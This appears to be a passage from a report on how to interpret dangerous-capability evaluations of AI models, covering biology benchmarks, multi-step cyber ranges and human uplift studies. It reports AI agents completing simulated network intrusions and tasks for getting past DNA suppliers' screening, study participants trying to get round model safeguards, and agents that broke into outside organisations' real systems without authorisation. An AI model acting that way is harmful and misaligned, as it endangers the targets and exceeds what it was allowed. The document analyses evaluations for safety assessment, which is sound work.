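The research organisation FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to test whether AI models could be useful assistants in biology research. Its multiple-choice questions cover tasks such as reading figures, working with DNA sequences and planning experiments. AI companies often use parts of it to measure dangerous knowledge, although FutureHouse did not design it for that purpose.

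One of those parts is ProtocolQA, which uses published protocols (written procedures for experiments) with errors planted in them. The model has to find what is wrong. For the radio, this would be like taking a circuit from a hobby magazine, changing one component, and asking why the set no longer works. This is closer to practice than a quiz about capacitors, since the model has to connect a detail in the instructions with a bad result.

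Ho and Berg object that the planted errors may not resemble the mistakes people really make, and that an attacker could read the correct protocol, which is public. The second objection seems more serious, because a beginner who has the published protocol doesn't need a model that can spot errors in an altered copy. A model may also find a planted error by remembering the original text, without understanding why the change matters.

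Skill at finding errors in protocols could still be useful where no correct version exists, such as when someone adapts a procedure to different equipment and it stops working. ProtocolQA would be good evidence of that skill if models found errors equally well in unpublished protocols. An evaluator could test this by having biologists write new protocols.

xAI uses an open-ended version in which the model has to name the most important mistake in the protocol without seeing any options. That removes the clues that spoil WMDP, but it doesn't answer either of Ho and Berg's objections. In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI treats its high score as a sign of broad scientific competence, and not as evidence that the model would help make a weapon. For this test that seems a fair reading. The score then fell from 87.0% to 79.6% with Grok 4.6, while the multiple-choice LAB-Bench score rose by almost ten points.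 Two tests of laboratory knowledge from the same family moved in opposite directions, which is a reason not to rest much on either alone.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to avoid most of these problems. Each of its troubleshooting questions describes an experiment, often with an image. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores on such tests, the writers wanted questions that matter for competent laboratory work and that a web search won't answer, and other experts reviewed them. Many of the questions depend on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is hard to put into words and that people usually pick up from colleagues or their own failures.

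Bryce Cai of SecureBio explains the format in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. The model gets the necessary information and has to say which of several factors are relevant. A question about radio repair might describe a radio that hums but picks up no station, include a photograph of the circuit board, and list five possible faults, any number of which could be real.

Guessing succeeds far less often when a model must select all the right options. If a question lists five possible faults and at least one is real, there are 31 possible answers. If the model gets credit only for the exact set, a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on WMDP. Picking the longest option doesn't help when the number of right options is unknown.

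The virologists who averaged 22.1% could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities. Their score is far better than chance on a test of this kind, though guessing would score higher on WMDP. It also suggests that the questions are hard to look up, because the virologists knew what to search for. Images aren't the main source of the difficulty. Reflection AI, which counts 279 questions in the test, says that 172 need an image, and experts score about the same, 21.1%, on the text-only part.

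The first models tested were already strong. Cai says that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, matched the median virologist in the virologist's own narrow field. TakeOverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 48%. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%, three times the experts' average. Higher scores are still possible, so the test can distinguish between leading models, which WMDP-Bio no longer can. Grok 4.6 scored lower, at 47.8%, on xAI's own companion test, Biosecurity VCT, but the card gives no expert score for that test, so the figure is hard to interpret.

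The factor of three exaggerates the model's lead. Suppose each question has five possible faults, and a person judges each one correctly 74% of the time. They would get all five right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). To score 67%, a model would need to judge each fault correctly about 92% of the time. Real questions don't divide up so neatly, and a person's errors on one question are probably related. Still, an expert who scores 22% may be right about most of each question.

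### When a model beats the experts

Some people read such scores as a sign that models have the practical knowledge a beginner lacks, and they have a good case. The usual reasons for dismissing a high score mostly don't apply here, because guessing rarely works, the answers are hard to find, and the questions cover the kind of trouble that makes beginners give up. Contamination remains possible, because developers share the test with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, but it would have to be extensive to explain a lead this large. Even Ho and Berg, who generally doubt that multiple-choice tests show uplift, think that beating experts on the VCT lends "special credibility" to the claim that models could help an amateur.

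On the other reading, the models have only shown that they are good at written troubleshooting. The question writer has already picked out the details that matter, which nobody does for a person at the bench. Someone whose radio hums has to notice the hum, think of checking the power supply, and describe the problem accurately enough for another person to help. The VCT also lists the possible explanations, and recognising the right one is easier than thinking of it. Cai himself calls the test limited because each question is a single exchange, whereas in practice a person would try the first suggestion, report what happened and ask again.

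The experts' low average supports this second reading. People who score 22% on the VCT still run successful virology experiments. Much of their competence must therefore come from things the test doesn't measure, namely manual skill, the habit of checking their work, and the chance to repeat failed experiments. A model that scores three times as high isn't three times as competent, and may be less competent than any of them at most of the job.

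But this argument weakens the score only as evidence that a model can do virology, not as evidence that it knows virology. An adviser who can't solder may still know why a radio hums. The VCT provides fairly strong evidence that the best current models' right answers reflect knowledge that would be useful in practice, while WMDP-Bio provides only weak evidence of this. It is still unclear whether models could apply that knowledge without the question writer's careful description and list of options. Evaluators could test this with little effort by giving models the same scenarios with no options and some irrelevant details added.

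SecureBio's newer tests include ABC-Bench, in which a model works as an agent and has to write a computer script or a laboratory protocol for a biological task instead of choosing from a list of answers. Cai reports that models match the median expert at this too, as long as they don't refuse. SecureBio has also validated some of the protocols in a laboratory, but Cai doesn't say how many it tried or how many failed.

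## From separate steps to a completed attack

Even if a model's correct answers reflect usable knowledge, someone making something has to solve a series of problems, and one failure can waste all the earlier successes.

### The product rule

Suppose that a task has n steps, that every step is necessary, and that success at one step makes success at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of completing the task is then the product of the chances for the steps:

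P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Take a radio project with four steps. Three of them need knowledge: choosing a circuit, working out the component values and planning the layout. The fourth is soldering very small parts by hand. A beginner with only the internet has a 50% chance of getting each knowledge step right and a 5% chance with the soldering, so the chance of a working radio is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.6%

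An AI model that is very good at electronics raises each knowledge step to 95% but does nothing for the soldering:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 4.3%

With the model, the beginner is about seven times as likely to succeed, but still fails more than 95% of the time. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one working radio, 1 − (1 − P)¹⁰, is about 6% without the model and 35% with it.

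Someone could cite the sevenfold rise as evidence that the model is dangerous, or the 4.3% as evidence that it isn't, and both figures would be correct. The sevenfold ratio comes entirely from the knowledge steps, since (0.95 ÷ 0.5)³ ≈ 6.9, and it would be the same if only one beginner in a million could solder. The 4.3% also depends on how many beginners can solder, which a quiz on electronics doesn't measure. So even a perfect set of knowledge questions could only support a claim about the ratio.

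To estimate the risk from either figure, you also need to know how many people will try. If 1,000 beginners make one attempt each, the expected number of working radios rises from about 6 to about 43. If only three try, there will most likely be no working radio either way. The risk also depends on how much harm a success would do. Someone who thinks one success could kill millions will reasonably worry about a rise from 0.6% to 4.3%, whereas a sevenfold rise from one in a billion might not justify much expense.

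Perfect answers to every knowledge question would raise the beginner's overall chance of success only from 4.3% to 5%. Raising the chance of success at the soldering step from 5% to 50% would bring the overall chance to 43%. Once a model does well on most steps, nearly all the remaining room for improvement is at the weakest one, which in biology may be hands-on skill. An average test score can hide an improvement at that step. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method that separates task difficulty from model ability. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk.

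### When the formula fails

Real projects break the formula's assumptions, sometimes in the attacker's favour and sometimes not.

If the same people tend to succeed at every step, multiplying average scores underestimates how often someone completes them all. Suppose half of all beginners have a 90% chance of getting each of the three knowledge steps right, and the other half have a 10% chance. The average is still 50%, so the formula gives a 12.5% chance of getting all three right, but the actual chance for a randomly chosen beginner is 36.5%. Making one step easier can also make another harder, as when the circuit that is easiest to design has the most joints to solder.

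Ten attempts improve the odds much less if they share a flaw. A beginner who trusts a wrong circuit diagram will build ten radios that don't work. The 5% for soldering might also mean that one beginner in twenty has steady hands and always succeeds, while the rest never do. Ten attempts would then give at most a 5% chance of a working radio, rather than 35%. But retries can also help more than the formula implies, because people learn from their failures.

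The beginner may be able to get around the hardest step by paying a repairer to do the soldering. If that works 80% of the time, the chance of a working radio with the model's help rises from 4.3% to 69%. Suggesting the repairer might be the most useful thing the model does, and a test on circuits would miss it. A threat model that follows one route gives the odds for that route only, but a person who is free to choose will look for an easier one.

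Finally, the user may be good at some of the steps. Someone who solders for a living but has never studied electronics might have a 95% chance of getting the soldering right. The model then raises their overall chance from 12% to 81%. The model, its test scores and the sevenfold ratio are the same as before, but this person will probably succeed. The retired television repairer gains nothing from the model because they already have a 95% chance at every step.

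Because of these complications, the product rule is more useful for identifying which steps matter than for predicting how often the whole task will succeed. Measuring that success rate requires attempting the whole task, which evaluators can do safely in cybersecurity.

### Whole cyberattacks in simulation

Evaluators can let a model attempt a complete attack on a simulated computer network, called a *cyber range*, without harming anyone. They also use two simpler methods. Question sets such as WMDP-Cyber test what a model knows. Single-skill exercises, often called capture-the-flag challenges, give it one target with a weakness to find and exploit, and it proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text.

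In 2025, models were much better at single exercises than at sequences of steps. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) describes a contest held that April by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges, about as well as the 403 human teams, but humans did far better on the final, multi-step challenges. Hack The Box was launching its own range for testing AI agents, so it had a commercial interest in the finding.

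Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes in *CyScenarioBench* how models fail at these sequences. A model may write code or analyse a network well, yet go wrong when it has to order such tasks, choose between branches or repair the results of its own mistakes. Irregular concludes that tests of separate tasks underestimate risk. For a model with these weaknesses, such tests seem to overestimate it, because they miss the weaknesses and make the model look more capable than it is. Irregular's conclusion would be right for a model that had just overcome them, since its scores on separate tasks might hardly change.

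The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most useful series of range results. Its first range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from studying the target to taking full control. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

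Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, half of the attack, but it never finished, so the average does not mean a 50% chance of success. The result may still understate the danger, because a real attacker who gets halfway might find something worth stealing.

Mythos Preview did not stand out nearly as much on simpler tests. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that it solved over 85% of AISI's apprentice-level exercises, roughly level with Opus 4.6 and two OpenAI models. The product rule offers one explanation. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, finishing 30% of the time would require 96.3% reliability at each step, and finishing 60% of the time would require 98.4%. That difference of about two percentage points is easy to miss in a test of single skills, even though it doubles the success rate over 32 steps.

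AISI's next results show the gap more clearly. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest single-skill tasks every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. AISI estimates that each of these tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. Yet GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10, and also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed to complete.

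With only ten attempts, these rates are rough. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so we can't conclude from The Last Ones alone that the newer Mythos Preview was better than the older one. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes an improvement more likely.

### A harder range

In both earlier experiments on The Last Ones, the designers had planted a route through the network. AISI then spent five months building "Zero Energy", a range with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

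| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
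| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times in a row. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of doing that, so Astra's true rate is probably higher. A typical successful run took it 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models had a goal but no instructions for reaching it. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. The designers had planted no route, so nobody could have calculated the odds of success in advance from a list of steps.

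Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three groups of single-skill exercises. The newer model scored 100% against 94% on simulated network attacks, and 100% against 85% on finding and exploiting weaknesses. At evading detection the two were almost equal, at 52% and 51%. These scores gave only a weak hint that one model would solve Zero Energy every time and the other never would. But if an attack had twenty steps as hard as the exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, a model that was 85% reliable at each step would finish only about 4% of the time.

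An agent can also make up for skills its user lacks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier RAND trial in which people had eight hours to work on exercises with chatbots from August 2025. The participants almost never solved the harder exercises, and the chatbots gave no statistically significant uplift. The researchers later gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands itself, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. The models had improved since the trial, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from letting the model act. But a person with a chatbot has to run each command, report the result and decide what to try next, and the agent did nearly all of that itself.

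Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use the progress another model had left on a target. Attempts therefore can't be assumed to be independent. In this case the dependence helps the attacker, because a failed attempt can make the next one easier.

### From a range to a defended network

A cyber range tests the whole chain of steps, but only under the conditions its designers set. AISI cautions that The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that a model wasn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. Mythos Preview also began with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

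Zero Energy addressed part of this objection with automated protection on its machines, separate zones for different parts of the business, and controls on administrators' accounts. But nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. Help Net Security lists other differences from a real target: AISI had turned off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, the software lacked recent updates, and the network had no cloud services or real users. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with an attack.

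The most important difference may have been a mistake in the network's setup that let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. AISI calls this "a position of assumed compromise" and plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network. The mistake effectively set the chance of success at an early step, getting into the network, to 100%. If a model could get into a real network only one time in ten, its perfect record on Zero Energy would become a success rate of about 10% per attempt.

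Retrying would also be riskier against a watchful defender. A failed attempt in a range uses up only time and computing power, but in a real network it may alert somebody who then closes the route. Irregular found scores of about 50% for evading detection, which suggests that this would matter. Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra made no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", whereas AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened. The two organisations built different tests and evidently mean different things by "hardened", which is awkward because OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold also refers to hardened targets.

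Other considerations suggest the results understate what the model can do. AISI describes them as a floor in a statement quoted by The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model might improve its performance. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the range, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one. But he also warns against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

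So Zero Energy probably understates the models' ability to attack a neglected network full of old software, and overstates their ability to attack one with skilled staff on watch. Still, it is much better evidence than a score on WMDP-Cyber, because it shows whether a model can put the steps together. That leaves the narrower question of how real networks differ from the simulated one. Zero Energy also weakens any safety argument that relies on models being unable to complete an attack.

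### Intrusions into real systems

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems without authorisation. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI mentions that intrusion when discussing a later model that was not involved.

These intrusions are direct evidence of hazardous capability, because the agents completed every step required to attack a real network that nobody had built as a test. No set of questions, however difficult, can provide this kind of evidence, because we would still have to infer from the answers that an agent could carry out the attack.

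But an intrusion doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. People hear about the successful ones and seldom learn how many failed, and the target may have had an unusual weakness. An intrusion also doesn't show what a customer could do with a released model whose safeguards are switched on. Evaluators can measure a success rate more easily on a range, where they can count every attempt and give each model the same target.

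Attacks that people carry out with AI are harder to interpret. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. "AI-assisted" might mean that a model ran most of the attack or that it helped write a convincing email. Such incidents show that attackers find the models useful, but they don't show how much uplift the models gave.

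### Biological tasks for agents

Biology has no equivalent of a cyber range because evaluators can't simulate a whole biological attack, including the laboratory work, on a computer. They can have an agent carry out some of the computer-based steps and can sometimes check a harmless version in a laboratory.

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *ABC-Bench*. They argue that a set of tests is most informative when its tasks match the steps of one pathway to harm, so that together they give an idea of whether a model could complete the pathway. Their three tasks involve designing pieces of DNA, getting past the checks that suppliers make on DNA orders, and programming a laboratory robot. They acknowledge that other steps on the pathway remain untested. The table gives average scores out of 1, excluding attempts the model refused.

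| Task | Human experts | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Suppliers' checks | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Programming a robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

The models did best where published methods exist and worst on the suppliers' checks, which required a new idea. If a pathway includes a step that requires a new idea, near-perfect scores on the other steps will not raise the chance of completing the pathway by much.

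Multiplying a model's three scores does not give its chance of completing all three tasks, because the scores are not probabilities of success. Liu and colleagues give partial credit for each requirement that an answer meets. A radio with four of its five stages working would score 0.8 on such a scale, even though it would not work. A score of 0.78 could come from a model that usually succeeds completely or from one that always gets something wrong. The researchers also ran each task separately, so a model's mistake on one task never carried over to the next.

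Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* that what such a result implies about risk depends on how evaluators define, design, run, score and document the test. Giving partial credit is one such choice, and ABC-Bench illustrates several others.

One is how to count refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score for designing DNA fragments even though it refused more than half of those attempts, and three of the eight models refused every attempt at the task on suppliers' checks. Like SecureBio's scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, the averages therefore reflect what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user would get.

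All eight models beat the median expert on every task they attempted in earnest, but Liu and colleagues required the experts to write computer code. Biologists would normally design DNA with a dedicated program or by hand, and some of the experts lost marks for programming errors. Each task had only 9 to 13 experts, who each had up to five hours and were paid $200. The comparison shows that models are better than many biologists at biology written as code, but their lead might shrink if the experts could use their usual tools.

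How evaluators run a test can also make a model look less capable than it is. In the laboratory check that Cai mentioned, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a robot to join harmless pieces of DNA. A human assistant sent the model photographs of the equipment and any error messages, and the model corrected its program until it ran. All three experiments worked. The model did worse in the simulated version, where it often failed to check its own work. Three successes are too few to establish reliability, since a method that works only 37% of the time would succeed three times in a row in about one case in twenty. But they suggest that feedback can turn a poor first attempt into a success, which a test that accepts only one submission can't measure.

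Reflection AI tried to account for the order of steps when it tested its Beam model. In a small trial without laboratory work, it compared how much Beam and another model, Kimi K3, helped a novice plan a hazardous biological task. Experts decided how much each part of the plan mattered to its success, and the scoring covered both the individual steps and their sequence. This should reflect the chance of completion better than a simple average, although it still depends on the experts' judgement of a plan that nobody carried out. Reflection AI treats the result as one piece of evidence, not as a measure of real-world capability.

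Two RAND studies also found that agents can do parts of a biological project, but not reliably. RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested eight agents on designing DNA, operating a machine that makes it, and writing laboratory procedures. Every agent produced sensible designs in some attempts, but performance varied. An agent's average performance matters more than its best attempt unless the attacker can recognise a good design and so keep trying until one appears.

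*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could choose and use specialist biology software. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function. All seven did worse when the question described a research project and they had to work out which function the project needed, even after the researchers allowed for refusals.

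The agents could also run the software, though few did so correctly every time. Many failures came from mishandling data or losing track of the task while working alone. Lee and colleagues gave them more biological detail in the instructions, as a more knowledgeable user might. This helped with some tasks but not others, and on one task many models seemed to do worse. The extra detail did not address the mistakes the agents were making on that task, so even a user who knows a lot of biology may struggle to predict what an agent needs to be told.

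## From the model's answers to what a user can do

A model that scores high on an electronics test may still be of little help to a beginner whose radio makes no sound. The model might be able to identify the fault in seconds, but she may leave the key detail out of her description or reject good advice because it sounds odd. Researchers can measure how much of a model's ability its users benefit from by comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

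### How an uplift study works

In the basic design, two groups attempt the same task, one with the internet and the other with the internet and the model. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, because people who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or more determined. Ideally, the markers don't know which group produced which answer. Keeping the internet-only group away from AI now takes some effort, since search engines show AI-written summaries above their results.

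Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the model alone as a third condition. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether people did well by working with the model or simply by passing on its answers. They also define a synergy ratio:

S = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people alone or of the model alone, whichever is higher)

Suppose beginners score 20% on a radio test with the internet, the model scores 60% by itself, and beginners with the model score 45%. The uplift is 45 ÷ 20 = 2.25, but S is only 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. The model more than doubled the beginners' score, but they would have scored 60% by copying its answers.

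A study also needs enough participants. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is a worse mistake than raising a false alarm, though most research methods are designed mainly to avoid false alarms. They want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. If that uplift is fivefold and 5% of beginners build a working radio unaided, a study needs roughly 75 people in each group. If only 1% do, it needs more than 450. A small study that finds no significant difference therefore doesn't show that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend following such a result with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an uplift large enough to matter.

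### Ratios, odds ratios and percentage points

Researchers can report the same gain in several ways, and the figures can look very different. Besides the simple ratio and the difference in percentage points, many use an *odds ratio*. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The odds ratio is the odds with the model divided by the odds without it. The table shows what an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean for groups of beginners with different chances of building a radio unaided.

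| Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 4.1 | 0.3 points |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 | 13 points |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 | 31 points |
| 90% | 97% | 1.1 | 7 points |

The odds ratio is nearly the same as the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but the two differ greatly when success is common. Someone who then reads an odds ratio of 4.16 as "four times as likely" will be badly wrong. For example, beginners who already succeed half the time can at most double their chance of success.

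The difference in percentage points is the most direct guide to risk, since multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of extra successes. But this only works if the percentages describe the task people are worried about. On a proxy test, easier questions would give a different figure for the same model and participants.

### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured uplift for 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no technical background, and most of those ten had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology. These ten worked through written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between access to models and access to only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program,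 did the coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without models.

The eight task sets included the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), LAB-Bench, ABC-Bench, two tests in the VCT's style (one on human pathogens and one on molecular biology), and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general exam. Participants had at least an hour and a half for each task and up to 13 hours for the longest, Long-Form Virology. Participants with access to models could consult several, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and compare the answers.

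The paper's summary says that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to an accuracy with models of between 12% and 27%, assuming 5% without them. The models clearly helped, but novices who had them still got most answers wrong.

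The gains varied a lot between tasks.

| Task set | Internet only | With models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | +22.6 points |
| Human pathogens test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | +30.9 points |
| ABC-Bench, designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | +61.1 points |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 points |

Judged by the ratio, models helped most on the VCT. Judged by percentage points, they helped most with designing DNA fragments.

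Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the task sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The novices scored 41% on the human pathogens test, where experts scored 31%, but only 25% on the molecular biology test, where experts scored 33%. The comparison favors the novices because they had up to 90 minutes for each question, while experts had 15 to 30.

Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On LAB-Bench, models scored about 61% and novices with models scored 42%. On the molecular biology test, the scores were 49% and 25%. These novices gained from the models, but their answers didn't reflect much of what the models could do.

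Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices with models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped using it early. The novices also had hours and a search engine, while the models answered from a single prompt. Either the posted questions or the extra time and search access could explain the seven-point lead.

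On Long-Form Virology, people with models did slightly worse than people without them, though the difference was not statistically significant. This task has six linked parts, so it resembles a real project more than the others do. However, everyone began by reading the published paper that described the method. Zhang and colleagues think this meant people had to understand a supplied source rather than search for the right one. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may come from help with finding the right source. But only about 15 people attempted Long-Form Virology, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss.

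Some features of the design limit how far the other results apply. The roughly 400 answers from participants without technical backgrounds came from only ten people, so they give a good idea of how much models helped those ten but a much poorer idea of how much models would help novices in general. Participants also knew whether they had models, which may have affected how hard they tried. The researchers paid participants by the hour with no bonus for right answers. Participants therefore had little reason to cheat, but an attacker would presumably care more about getting the answer right.

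Zhang and colleagues conclude that models may be lowering an important barrier to biological weapons, the need for specialised expertise. Their study shows that people with no training can draw on a model's knowledge, but it measured only benchmark scores. A novice who goes from 5% to 28% on the VCT has become better at choosing the right explanations from a list. This is uplift on a proxy, and it carries over to a weapons project only if the questions test what such a project requires.

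### Planning studies from 2024 and 2025

Earlier studies set people tasks that were closer to an attacker's problem, though still on paper. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise that RAND ran with models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers each had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan an attack for a fictional group. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a model.

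Eight experts marked the plans from 1 to 9, four of them for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. The researchers combined the marks by multiplication:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

Like the product rule, this formula lowers the score of a plan with one very weak part. A team with 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations scored 2.37 overall, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

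The internet-only plans averaged 3.52 and the plans made with models averaged 3.30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But twelve teams are too few to rule out a useful effect, since the published statistics are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The experts did not judge any of the plans satisfactory.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study with less time for each person. It had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and half of each group could use GPT-4. Each participant had up to five hours to do five research tasks, which covered different stages of making a biological threat. Each task concerned a different organism so that nobody could combine the answers into a recipe. Markers who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the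 answers out of 10.

GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the large number of comparisons it had made. According to a footnote, the result would have been significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this kind of strict correction can hide a real risk. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. The experts' larger gain therefore doesn't show that expertise helps people use a model.

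Both studies reported their limitations, and Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that readers should not treat the findings as conclusive. By the following year, results pointed to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures.

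These groups had only 8 to 10 people, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI developers and reports that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic attributes the change since RAND's study to better models. This probably explains part of it, but Anthropic had also removed the safeguards, while one of RAND's two models refused many detailed questions. The studies can't show how much each difference mattered.

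Ho and Berg were puzzled by the threshold that Anthropic set for its Opus 4 trial. The company took 25% as the internet-only score and said that a fivefold uplift would mean significant additional risk, but that would require a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, even a perfect plan is only a fourfold uplift, so no model could reach the threshold. The scale may have gone higher, but Anthropic published neither its range nor the marking scheme. An odds ratio of five would make sense, since it would mean a rise from 25% to 62.5%, but Vaccaro and colleagues report that Anthropic used the simple ratio of scores.

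Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further than Anthropic in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND also published. They argue that existing models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Their examples are evidence of what models can do, but they don't measure uplift.

### What gets lost between model and user

Users have to know what to ask a model. Zhang and colleagues largely removed this difficulty because their participants had a written question they could copy into the model. About 80% asked models for direct answers to key questions. Somebody planning a real project has a goal but no list of questions, so the planning studies better test whether users know what to ask.

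RAND added two teams whose members had operational experience but knew little about biology or AI models. Both had access to a model, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. Mouton and colleagues can't say whether the models helped these teams at all, because there were no matching internet-only teams. But access to a model clearly didn't make up for the knowledge they lacked. In a small sample of conversations, OpenAI found that experts asked GPT-4 more detailed questions than students did.

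A user must also notice when the model is wrong. One RAND team said it had "been successful getting the information" it needed from its model, and then received the lowest viability score of the twelve main teams. Another team thought that checking the model's answers took about as much time as the model saved. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how confident they were, and found that people with models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain. The figure for people without models was about 35%, so the models improved their users' judgement but still left them far too confident.

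Trusting a model too little can hurt a user's results as much as trusting it too much. Zhang and colleagues report that 83% of participants who had models tried to verify the answers, and that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Some arithmetic shows how checking could lower a score.

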